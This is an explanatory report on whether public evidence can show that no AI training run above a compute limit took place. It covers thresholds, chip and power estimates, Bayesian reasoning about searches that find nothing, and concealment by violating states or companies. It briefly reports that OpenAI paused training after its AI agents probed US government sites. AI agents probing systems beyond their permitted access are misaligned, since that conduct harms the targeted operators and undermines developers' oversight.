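# Can open-source evidence establish that a frontier training run did not take place?

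## The question and the kinds of evidence

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), verification means checking whether a company or state has followed a rule about how it builds or uses AI systems. One often-discussed rule limits the size of a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. This rule is hard to check because complying with it means not carrying out a run above the limit.

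Take a simple case. Two rival countries agree that for six months no one on their territory will train a model with more than a stated amount of computation. The six months pass, and both governments announce that they complied. A journalist asks an outside analyst whether that is true. The analyst has no security clearance and no invitation to visit anyone's data centers, the buildings that house computers by the thousand. What the analyst does have is open-source evidence, meaning information that anyone may lawfully obtain or buy: commercial satellite images, building permits, company filings, job postings. (The phrase has nothing to do with open-source software.)

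A single good find might be enough to show that one of the countries cheated. The conclusion that both kept their word is a negative claim, meaning a statement that something did not happen within stated limits of size, place and time, and no single find can establish it. The analyst has to look everywhere the run could have taken place, and needs some reason to think that looking would have revealed it. How far public evidence can support such a claim depends first on what a training run physically is.

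### What a training run is and what it needs

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. In the first stage of training a language model, computers feed it a stretch of text, have it predict the next word, compare its prediction with the actual word, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words. Developers then add stages in which the model attempts tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software, and the training program adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. The training run includes all these stages, from the first step to the finished weights.

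Inference is the use of the finished model, whose weights no longer change, to answer requests. The same chips can do both training and inference, which is a large part of the analyst's difficulty, but the two workloads differ. The first stage of training is a single job in which thousands of chips work on the same weights and must keep exchanging results, day and night, for weeks or months. Inference consists of many separate requests, which different buildings can answer independently, and demand for it tends to follow customers' waking hours. However, a model that attempts tasks in the later stages of training generates answers much as it would for a customer, so part of a training run puts the same kind of load on the chips as inference does.

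The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations its chips perform, counted in FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade, a roughly million-fold increase.

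Training at this scale requires a lot of equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts any use of thousands of AI chips for several months as "large-scale". A developer with half the chips needs roughly twice as long, so a violator of a six-month agreement would need some minimum number of chips to finish in time. Those chips draw electricity continuously and turn nearly all of it into heat, so they need a strong grid connection or on-site generators, cooling equipment, and a building to hold it all. The run also needs researchers to design it and engineers to keep it going when hardware fails.

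The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies are spending roughly $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2 percent of US GDP. It puts worldwide spending on data centers at almost $1 trillion.

This physical scale is the best reason to think an outsider could notice a large run. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave little trace. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that computing hardware, by contrast, is physical and countable and comes from few suppliers. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. But with a trillion dollars a year going into lawful data centers, a violator might be able to use an ordinary data center that observers already know about instead of putting up a suspicious new building.

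### Three sources of knowledge

Evidence about what happened in those six months can come from open sources, national technical means, or access. National technical means are a state's own intelligence collection, such as spy satellites and intercepts, used to check another state's compliance. Access is whatever the party under scrutiny agrees to allow, such as inspectors in its buildings, interviews with its staff, or meters on its chips.

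Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods differently, by how much cooperation each requires. The group that needs no consent from the suspected country, which they call national technical means, includes remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. This grouping makes sense for a government, which can use all of these methods, but the journalist's analyst can use only some of them. Anyone with the money can buy a satellite image that shows objects less than a meter across, but only a state is in a position to get electricity-grid data through espionage, one of the routes Wasil and colleagues mention, or to make banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware. For this report, who can get a piece of information matters more than whether the suspect consented to its collection.

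Specialists do not rate the public material highly. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification: security features built into chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that record data such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with personnel, and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. They list satellite images and open-source information separately, as "less robust" supplements. This ranking applies a hard standard, because a method has to work against a state determined to conceal what it is doing, but the journalist's question also matters most in that situation.

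Analysts rely on open-source evidence partly because the better methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates for verification hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. National intelligence is available today, but Baker and colleagues list as a drawback that third parties have trouble verifying its findings. If a government announces that its satellite images show no sign of a training run, everyone else has to take its word, whereas anyone who doubts an open-source analyst's conclusion can check the published images and permits.

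The other reason is that many interested parties, such as journalists, have no other evidence. Small states have a stake in whether large ones keep an agreement on AI, but most have no spy satellites and may be left out when the large states negotiate access. Civil-society groups also have only open sources, and some have used them well. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, which used commercial imagery to reveal maintenance, new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Detecting that activity was impressive, but it is weak evidence of how well the group could have shown that a site was idle or that no second site existed.

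Rival companies belong on the list as well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American AI leaders increasingly agree a slowdown may soon be necessary, but are convinced that no lab can risk slowing down alone. A company in that position badly wants to know what its competitors are training, but it has no intelligence service and is unlikely to be allowed to inspect their facilities.

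Nuclear arms control is a rough guide to the analyst's position. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear specialists Panda and James McKeon complain that people working on AI tend to confuse two jobs. One is that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks inside a state that a civilian nuclear program stays civilian. The other is arms control, in which states check one another under treaties. Its methods range from extremely intrusive, as under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, to entirely remote, as with the monitoring network of the nuclear test ban. The journalist's question belongs at the remote end of arms control, but the analyst lacks the agreed protocol that treaty monitors work under.

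### The two halves of the task

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two goals, which show how much the journalist is asking for. The first is to check that owners have accurately described their declared uses of large-scale computing. The second is to check that there are no undeclared uses. For this, the verifier must account for the use of known AI data centers and show that no one has hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for a violation.

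For an analyst with only public evidence, the goal about declarations mostly reduces to the first of those halves. Companies rarely publish a log of what each building computed, so there is little to audit, and the question becomes whether a known data center spent the six months on the forbidden run or on something else. The other half is whether there is a data center the analyst doesn't know about. The search area for that is in principle the whole territory of both countries, or more if either could rent computers abroad.

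To establish that a training run did not take place, an analyst must rule out both the known data centers and any hidden ones. Even if no known data center hosted the run, a hidden one could have. A complete list of AI data centers in both countries would not be enough either, because the run could have taken place at any site on the list that was large enough. Finding more sites doesn't remove the problem, since the analyst must then show that each new site did not host the run.

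Suppose the analyst is 90 percent sure that no known data center hosted the run and 80 percent sure that no hidden facility did. Confidence that there was no run at all must then be between 70 and 80 percent, and it is 72 percent if the two judgments are independent. Better evidence about known data centers could not raise it above 80 percent, because it cannot exceed the lower of the two figures.

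For Baker and colleagues, the undeclared facilities that matter are those that could be used for a violation. The analyst therefore only has to show that the facilities left unlocated are together too small to have finished the run in six months, and does not have to locate every undeclared server room. The difficulty of showing this depends heavily on where the agreement sets its limit.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

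Until recently, only a small group of researchers discussed this topic. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a longer extract, in which the signatories wrote that the world today "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. In response to the letter, the policy group IFP recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with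 national AI institutes jointly build technical capacity for verification.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sets out a three-step plan, and two of the steps involve checking compliance. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Amodei calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The third step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, to the extent possible, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for legislation that include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Embedded evaluators depend on access, so they may work very well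 where a company lets them in but can't help an observer judge a company or country that doesn't.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on November 30 with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose evolving limits on how far AI may outstrip people, with developers required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, quotes this proposal and dismisses it as no limit at all. The proposal puts the burden of proof for checking on the developer. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

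What a limit measures affects how well outsiders can check it. Measuring perplexity requires the model, or at least the probabilities it assigns to words, and no satellite image or building permit contains those. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training, so outsiders would have to verify whether a company took enough time over its safeguards, which is no easier to observe. A cap on computation, like the one in the journalist's case, is probably the easiest of these limits to check with public evidence, because computation has a physical footprint.

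OpenAI has already made a claim of the kind that the journalist wants checked. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), published by the Associated Press on September 26, 2026, reported OpenAI's statement that it had paused training of its latest models, its second such halt in three months. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Nothing in the report suggests that the statement was false. But a company that stops training can keep serving customers from the same kind of chips, so its buildings may stay hot and its power use high, and a competitor watching from outside might notice no change. Anyone testing the statement would also have to settle, before looking at any images, which models it covered and how much computation would count as breaking it.

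## Stating the claim and working out how big the run would be

Before looking at evidence, the analyst has to make the claim "no frontier training run took place" testable by fixing a threshold, an actor, a territory, a period, and a rule for what counts as one run. Suppose the analyst learns that a company trained a large model during the six months of the agreement. The company might answer that the model was well below the frontier, that the chips were in a third country, and that most of the training happened before the agreement began. All of that could be true, and whether any of it matters depends on how the claim was defined.

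### Threshold, actor, territory and period

The claim needs to give a threshold in FLOP rather than just say "frontier", because frontier runs keep getting larger. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training computation grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a run as large as today's largest would be only a twenty-fifth the size of the largest run two years from now.

A claim can cover an actor or a territory, and the two are easy to confuse. The journalist's agreement covers a territory, so it binds a foreign company that rents chips there but not a domestic company that rents them abroad. OpenAI's statement that it had paused training covers one actor, wherever its chips are. A treaty can cover both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have each state promise not to conduct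 runs above a limit and not to permit anyone within its jurisdiction to do so. This draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI. Public evidence is better suited to claims about territory, because a satellite image shows where a building is, while the contracts that determine who computes in it are often secret.

The claim needs start and end dates, and a rule for runs that cross either one. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). If runs last that long, many of those that overlap a six-month period will start before it or end after it.

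### What counts as one run

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks. This definition covers nearly everything a developer might do to a model's weights, but it doesn't specify where one run ends and the next begins. Three cases show why an analyst needs a more exact rule.

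A run that pauses and later resumes from its saved weights is still one run, so 6×10^25 FLOP in January and another 6×10^25 in May add up to a run of 1.2×10^26. Counting is harder when the pause spans the start of the agreement. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a company had already done 9×10^25 when the agreement took effect. Another 10^25 brings the run to the limit if the analyst counts from the first training step, but only to a tenth of the limit if the analyst counts from the date the agreement took effect.

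Both rules are reasonable, but an analyst with only open sources is better off counting the operations performed within the period, and saying so. The European Union's AI Act uses cumulative training computation, as *Beyond Training* (2026) notes in a survey of existing thresholds, but an outsider could hardly check a cumulative limit. The company in the example could finish the run in six months with about 1,600 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and public records are unlikely to show how much of it was done beforehand.

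People who count models may miss a long spell of reinforcement learning on an old model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, since the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. That rule is sensible for counting models, but an analyst who followed it could overlook six months of heavy training on existing weights. The MIRI draft treats any training of a pre-agreement model as "post-training" and bans it above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the draft's general limit. Scher and colleagues explain that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these models have public weights, which nobody can recall, but states could still prevent large modifications.

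Further training of this kind can be a large part of a frontier model's development. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI kept the total down by starting from a smaller model and relying on reinforcement learning to improve it. For the journalist's question, it is simplest to treat new training of an old model as a separate run. The count of computation should include generating the model's practice answers, since the training could not happen without them.

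In the last and most difficult case, a company trains four models with 4×10^25 FLOP each, all below the limit, and then uses them to make a fifth, either by merging their weights or by having them write its training data. Training a model on another model's output, called distillation, can save a great deal of computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the teacher's computation. Counting only the student's computation would make such a run look some thirty times smaller than the work behind it. But counting the computation behind every earlier model would also be absurd, because a university that trained a tiny model on text from GPT-6 would then have to count the whole of OpenAI's run.

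A workable compromise is to add up all the training that one developer did toward one final model within the period, however many buildings it was spread over. This leaves out discarded experiments, which Epoch AI also excludes when it estimates training computation. Outsiders can't easily tell which runs served the final model, but they may not need to. If all of a company's chips together could not have performed 10^26 operations in six months, it doesn't matter how the company divided its work.

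The journalist's claim is then roughly that, between January 1 and June 30, no one used computers in either country to perform more than 10^26 operations to train a single model. The count includes only operations within those dates and combines all runs by one developer that fed into the model. This wording is clumsy, but a single well-documented run could prove the claim false.

### The thresholds people use and the largest known runs

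The choice of 10^26 FLOP is partly convention. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra obligations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that 10^26 has emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny.

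These laws don't forbid a run of that size, but they impose duties on developers who carry one out, and regulators learn of the run mainly because the developer reports it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all the jurisdictions it examined relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. An analyst can therefore use the legal threshold, but the laws provide no method for testing whether a run reached it.

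*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name compute thresholds for a ban. The strictest, the MIRI draft, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require reporting from 10^22. Another sets its ban at 10^25, and two set theirs at 10^27, so the limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Those last two would also cap the speed of a computing cluster, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second. The higher cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at their peak 16-bit speed. A speed cap is probably easier to check from outside than a cap on total operations, because the analyst would only need to show how large a cluster is, not how it was used.

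The largest runs have passed most of these numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and that xAI's later Grok 4 took about 5×10^26. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost 10^27 FLOP, nearly fifty times GPT-4's 2.1×10^25. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, gives a guess of 1.3×10^27 FLOP for what is "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a forecast of about 2×10^28 for a model in 2028.

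These are all outsiders' estimates. Bhatia notes that the big AI companies give no details of their training procedures, so the true record could well be higher. But the estimates are enough to show that 10^26 is no longer the frontier. It is about a tenth of the largest known run, and Epoch AI projected in 2025 that around 30 notable models would exceed it by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one). A ban at 10^26 would therefore stop a lot of ordinary commercial work. The MIRI limit is about a thousandth of what GPT-6 Astra took. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the roughly 3×10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in mid-2025, partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms.

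### From operations to chips and megawatts

Satellites can't see FLOP. To know what to look for, the analyst has to turn the threshold into chips and electricity, and the first step is a single division:

chips = total FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × seconds)

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, according to its maker. Utilization is the share of that speed that goes into useful training. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and some fail.

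A training run of 10^26 FLOP completed in 90 days would need about 32,500 H100s at 40 percent utilization. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so at that utilization it does about 396 trillion useful operations a second. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, each chip does about 3.08×10^21 operations. Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives the number of chips.

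An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment, which gives about 1,450 watts per chip, or 47 megawatts (MW) for 32,500 chips. This is the IT power, the electricity drawn by all the computers in the building. To include cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI assumes that peak power for the whole facility is 1.2 times IT power at the largest cloud companies, which gives 57 MW, and 1.4 times elsewhere, which gives 66 MW.

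The same steps work for Nvidia's B200, a newer chip installed in racks of 72 in many of the data centers that have opened since 2025. It performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws up to 1,200 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other computing equipment, so each B200 accounts for about 2,090 watts of IT power. The table assumes 40 percent utilization and a facility factor of 1.2 throughout.

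| Size of run (FLOP) | Days | H100s | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) | B200s | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 30 | 97,500 | 140 | 170 | 38,600 | 81 | 97 |
| 10^26 | 90 | 32,500 | 47 | 57 | 12,900 | 27 | 32 |
| 10^26 | 180 | 16,300 | 24 | 28 | 6,400 | 13 | 16 |
| 10^27 | 30 | 975,000 | 1,400 | 1,700 | 386,000 | 810 | 970 |
| 10^27 | 90 | 325,000 | 470 | 570 | 129,000 | 270 | 320 |
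| 10^27 | 180 | 163,000 | 240 | 280 | 64,000 | 130 | 160 |
| 10^28 | 30 | 9.8 million | 14,000 | 17,000 | 3.9 million | 8,100 | 9,700 |
| 10^28 | 90 | 3.3 million | 4,700 | 5,700 | 1.3 million | 2,700 | 3,200 |
| 10^28 | 180 | 1.6 million | 2,400 | 2,800 | 640,000 | 1,300 | 1,600 |

Each row describes the same computing capacity twice. Analysts often express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak performance. A B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so 12,900 B200s and 32,500 H100s are both 32,500 H100e. But the B200s need only a little over half as much electricity, so an analyst who looks for the power demand of H100s could miss a violator with newer chips.

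Epoch AI estimates that each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has a facility power of 147 MW. A 90-day run of 10^26 would take up less than half of one building with H100s, and less than a quarter with B200s. Over the same period, a 10^27 run on B200s would need a little more than two buildings, and a 10^28 run about 22. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, the B200s and buildings for a 90-day run would cost roughly $1 billion at 10^26 and $100 billion at 10^28.

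A 90-day run at the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP needs only 325 H100s or 129 B200s, and the B200s would fit in two racks. It is hard to see how any outside observer could rule out a run that small. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead requires states to declare any cluster above 16 H100 equivalents and open it to inspection.

An analyst trying to show that no run took place has to assume that the violator used all the time available, even though a company in a hurry might finish in 30 days. For a six-month agreement, that means using the 180-day rows, where 10^26 FLOP takes only 6,400 B200s and 16 MW. That is far below the 100 MW or so under which even careful public searches may miss many data centers. A year-long agreement halves both figures, so a long agreement is harder to verify than a short one with the same threshold, if the threshold applies to the whole period.

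A developer would stretch a run only so far, because chips and algorithms improve and beyond some length it is better to start later. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* uses these trends to estimate the longest sensible run, and attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer training. This reasoning applies to commercial developers, but a violator with few chips and no other way to reach the threshold might accept an inefficient schedule.

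The other assumptions matter less, but they can add up. At 30 percent utilization, the 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 43,300 H100s instead of 32,500, and at 50 percent it needs 26,000. The choice of number format has a larger effect. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which an H100 processes twice as fast. If utilization stayed the same, that would halve the requirement to about 16,000 chips and 24 MW. The MIRI draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so developers can't use the format to reduce their declared total.

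All this makes the table a set of middling estimates. A cautious analyst would search for something about half the size it gives.

The capacity to do a run is also not evidence that one took place. Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could already do around 70 GPT-4-sized training runs in the time GPT-4's took. At 2.1×10^25 FLOP each, those runs would total about 1.5×10^27 FLOP, more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That is the capacity of a single site, which has plenty of lawful uses.

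### Why a fixed threshold and a fixed capability drift apart

People who want to limit training mostly care about what the resulting model can do. Scher and colleagues say that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, so they use computation as a proxy. The proxy becomes less reliable every year, because researchers find better algorithms and assemble better training data, and the same capability then takes fewer operations to reach. This gain is usually called algorithmic efficiency, although Epoch AI suspects that most of it comes from the data.

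How fast the training computation needed for a given capability falls is very uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several capability levels, it picks out the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them and measures how quickly this minimum fell. It then averages the results using subjective weights.

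That method is simple, but only a few models support each line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method, which it called "quite unreliable", and got estimates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median around 10. Estimating is also difficult because companies rarely disclose training computation, developers may tune models for the tests that measure capability, and public data on post-training is scarce. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that existing estimates of efficiency progress disagree by an order of magnitude.

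The disagreement matters a great deal over the life of an agreement. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. After two years it would take about 10^25 if efficiency improves threefold a year, 10^24 if it improves tenfold, and 3×10^22 if it improves sixtyfold. At the tenfold rate, a violator could match today's 10^26 model in 90 days with those two racks of B200s, so a true finding that no run exceeded 10^26 FLOP would give little assurance that nobody had trained a model that capable.

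There is some evidence that progress would be slower under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer designs at different sizes and found that the gains depend heavily on scale. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, replacing an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3×10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 gives a factor of more than 20,000. If that pattern holds, part of what looks like steady invention comes from ever larger runs, and developers limited to small runs would benefit less. But the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the experiments leave out better data and post-training, which a cap on run size would not obviously stop.

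A fixed threshold also becomes too low as chips improve and spending grows, because more ordinary developers cross it and press for a higher one. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* pointed out early on that regulators have to raise the threshold to spare small companies, but each increase lets through more capable models than before. *The Closing Window* concludes instead that the threshold must come down as training becomes more efficient. The MIRI draft lets a technical body change the threshold and also restricts research into better algorithms. Even that would not completely stop capability from rising, since a developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, and *Beyond Training* found no existing threshold that applies to inference.

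People often confuse falling prices with falling computation. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than for any other transformative technology in history. That is the price of using a finished model. It can fall because chips get cheaper or because competitors cut their margins, and neither changes how many operations training takes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate the causes and found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Better algorithms explained only about threefold, and even that figure is for running models, not training them. An analyst who mistook a tenfold annual fall in price for a tenfold fall in computation, when the true figure was threefold, would be wrong by a factor of 11 after two years.

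## What a search that finds nothing shows

If both countries in the journalist's case kept to the limit of 10^26 FLOP, a careful analyst will find no forbidden run, but the analyst might also find none if one of them cheated. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, invoked the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" when no weapons of mass destruction turned up after the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

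The more likely a search was to find a training run if one took place, the stronger the evidence that none did when the search finds nothing. When nobody in a large drug trial gets sick, doctors rightly take that as evidence that the drug is safe, because a harmful drug would probably have made somebody sick. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is true of a search that could not have succeeded. An analyst who looked for a run only in the sports pages, for example, would learn nothing from not finding it.

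### The updating rule

The calculation uses two numbers. The prior probability, p, is the probability the analyst gave to a run having taken place before searching for evidence of it. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the search would have found the run if it had taken place.

With a prior of 10 percent, 100 out of 1,000 agreements like this one would involve a forbidden run. If d is 46 percent, the analysts find 46 of those runs and miss 54. In the other 900 cases, they find nothing because there was no run. A run therefore took place in 54 of the 954 cases where the search found nothing, or 5.7 percent. If d is 90 percent, the analysts miss only 10 runs, and the figure is 10 out of 910, or 1.1 percent.

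In symbols, the chance that a run took place and the analyst missed it is p(1 − d). The chance of finding nothing at all is that figure plus 1 − p, the chance that there was no run, which adds up to 1 − pd. Dividing gives the rule:

probability of a run after an empty search = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Odds are often easier to work with. A prior of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, and a search that finds nothing multiplies those odds by 1 − d, the chance that the search would miss a run that took place.

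It is hard to estimate d, the probability that the search would detect a run if one took place. A public census has located about 46 percent of all AI computing capacity, but that share is not d, because an analyst can locate a data center without detecting a run inside it. If the run was equally likely to be anywhere in the total capacity, and the analyst would recognize only half of the runs at located sites, d is 23 percent, and finding nothing lowers the probability of a run only from 10 percent to 7.9 percent.

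A search that finds nothing also changes where a run, if there was one, is likely to have taken place. Suppose the initial 10 percent chance of a run consists of 6 percent for a known data center and 4 percent for a hidden site, and that the analyst would detect 90 percent of runs at known sites but only 20 percent at hidden ones. After finding nothing, the analyst should put the overall chance of a run at about 4 percent, with hidden sites accounting for 84 percent of that. Searching the known sites again would therefore help little. Raising detection there from 90 to 99 percent would lower the overall chance only to 3.5 percent, while raising detection at hidden sites from 20 to 60 percent would lower it to 2.4 percent.

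### Why rivals disagree about the same evidence

The result depends heavily on the prior, as the table shows.

| Prior probability of a run | After an empty search, d = 46% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 35% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 68% | 29% | 3.8% |

Before the search, a neutral state might put the chance that a run took place at 10 percent, while a rival with bad experience of the other side might put it at 80 percent. Both could then read the same report that the search found nothing, and agree that it had a 90 percent chance of finding a run if there was one. If both reason correctly, the neutral state's estimate falls to about 1 percent and the rival's to about 29 percent, which is high enough to justify the rival preparing a run of its own. A state that was already certain a run took place would remain certain,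 however good the search.

To put the chance of a run below 5 percent after a search finds nothing, the neutral state therefore needs the search to have a detection probability of about 53 percent. The suspicious rival, whose reaction matters most, needs almost 99 percent. Open-source evidence might plausibly reach the lower figure for a large enough run, but it is hard to believe that it could reach the higher one.

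The two states can still use the analyst's work without settling their disagreement about motives. The prior depends on political questions, such as how much a government stands to gain from cheating and whether it has cheated before. Outsiders can hope to agree on the detection probability, d, because it depends on satellites, permits and power lines. If the analyst publishes an estimate of d, each reader can apply it to their own prior.

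### Combining several sources

No single public source gives a high detection probability, so an analyst combines several. If three searches each miss half of all runs, and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given run is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. But if one act of concealment defeats all three, they miss the same runs, and that chance is still 50 percent.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that methods could be combined like layers of Swiss cheese, with the strengths of one covering the weaknesses of another. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses. Satellite images, building permits and grid connections are all mainly good for discovering a large new building with a large power supply, so all three could miss a run inside a data center that already has lawful customers. Similarly, three newspaper articles that repeat the same company statement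 amount to one source. Reports from employees would have different weaknesses from the first three methods, since an engineer might know what the chips were doing.

In real cases, the searches' misses are usually partly correlated. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the violator's arrangements defeat all the searches at once, and that otherwise the misses are independent. If each search misses half of all runs overall, three together miss about 24 percent. Adding more searches of the same kind cannot bring that below 20 percent.

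The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how much it can matter that two signals might fail together. The plane disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, carrying two recorders, each with a beacon designed to emit sound underwater. Ships listened along the planned flight path for 31 days and heard neither beacon. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later estimated the chance that ships within range would have heard at least one. They gave each beacon an 80 percent chance of surviving the crash, and the ships a 90 percent chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92 percent chance of hearing at least one. If the beacons were mounted so close together that they would survive or fail as a pair, the chance was 72 percent. The team gave the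 second possibility three times the weight of the first and settled on 77 percent.

The silence therefore counted heavily against the area the ships had covered, but the wreck was there. Investigators later recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a charged battery, but it gave no signal. Stone and colleagues conclude that both beacons had probably failed. They had already doubted the beacons and had drawn a second map of likely locations that assumed neither had worked. The wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map, and a new search in 2011 found it within a week. An analyst looking for a training run could similarly calculate the result twice, once with every source and once without the source that seems most likely to have failed.

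### An opponent who hides

Nobody was hiding the plane, but a government that breaks an agreement will probably try to hide its training run. The simplest way to estimate d, the probability that a search finds a run that took place, is to test the search method on known data centers and count how many it finds. That estimate is unreliable for a hidden run because most owners of the known data centers had no reason to hide them.

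According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Joshua Clymer's classifier for recognizing data centers from satellite images correctly identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its test. It missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. From this and other evidence, *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are detectable if nobody conceals them, but that observers cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 if someone actively does. The journalist's case falls inside that range, since a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over six months needs about 16,300 H100-equivalents. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is therefore encouraging, but the analyst can't use it as the detection probability for this case.

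An analyst who assumes that a search detects concealed sites as reliably as open ones can greatly underestimate the chance that a run took place. Suppose, hypothetically, that a search finds 90 percent of openly operated sites but only 30 percent of concealed ones, and that four out of five violators would conceal theirs. The search would then detect 42 percent of violations. If the chance of a run was 10 percent before the search, it is 6.1 percent after the search finds nothing. Using the 90 percent detection rate for every site would give 1.1 percent, less than a fifth of the correct figure.

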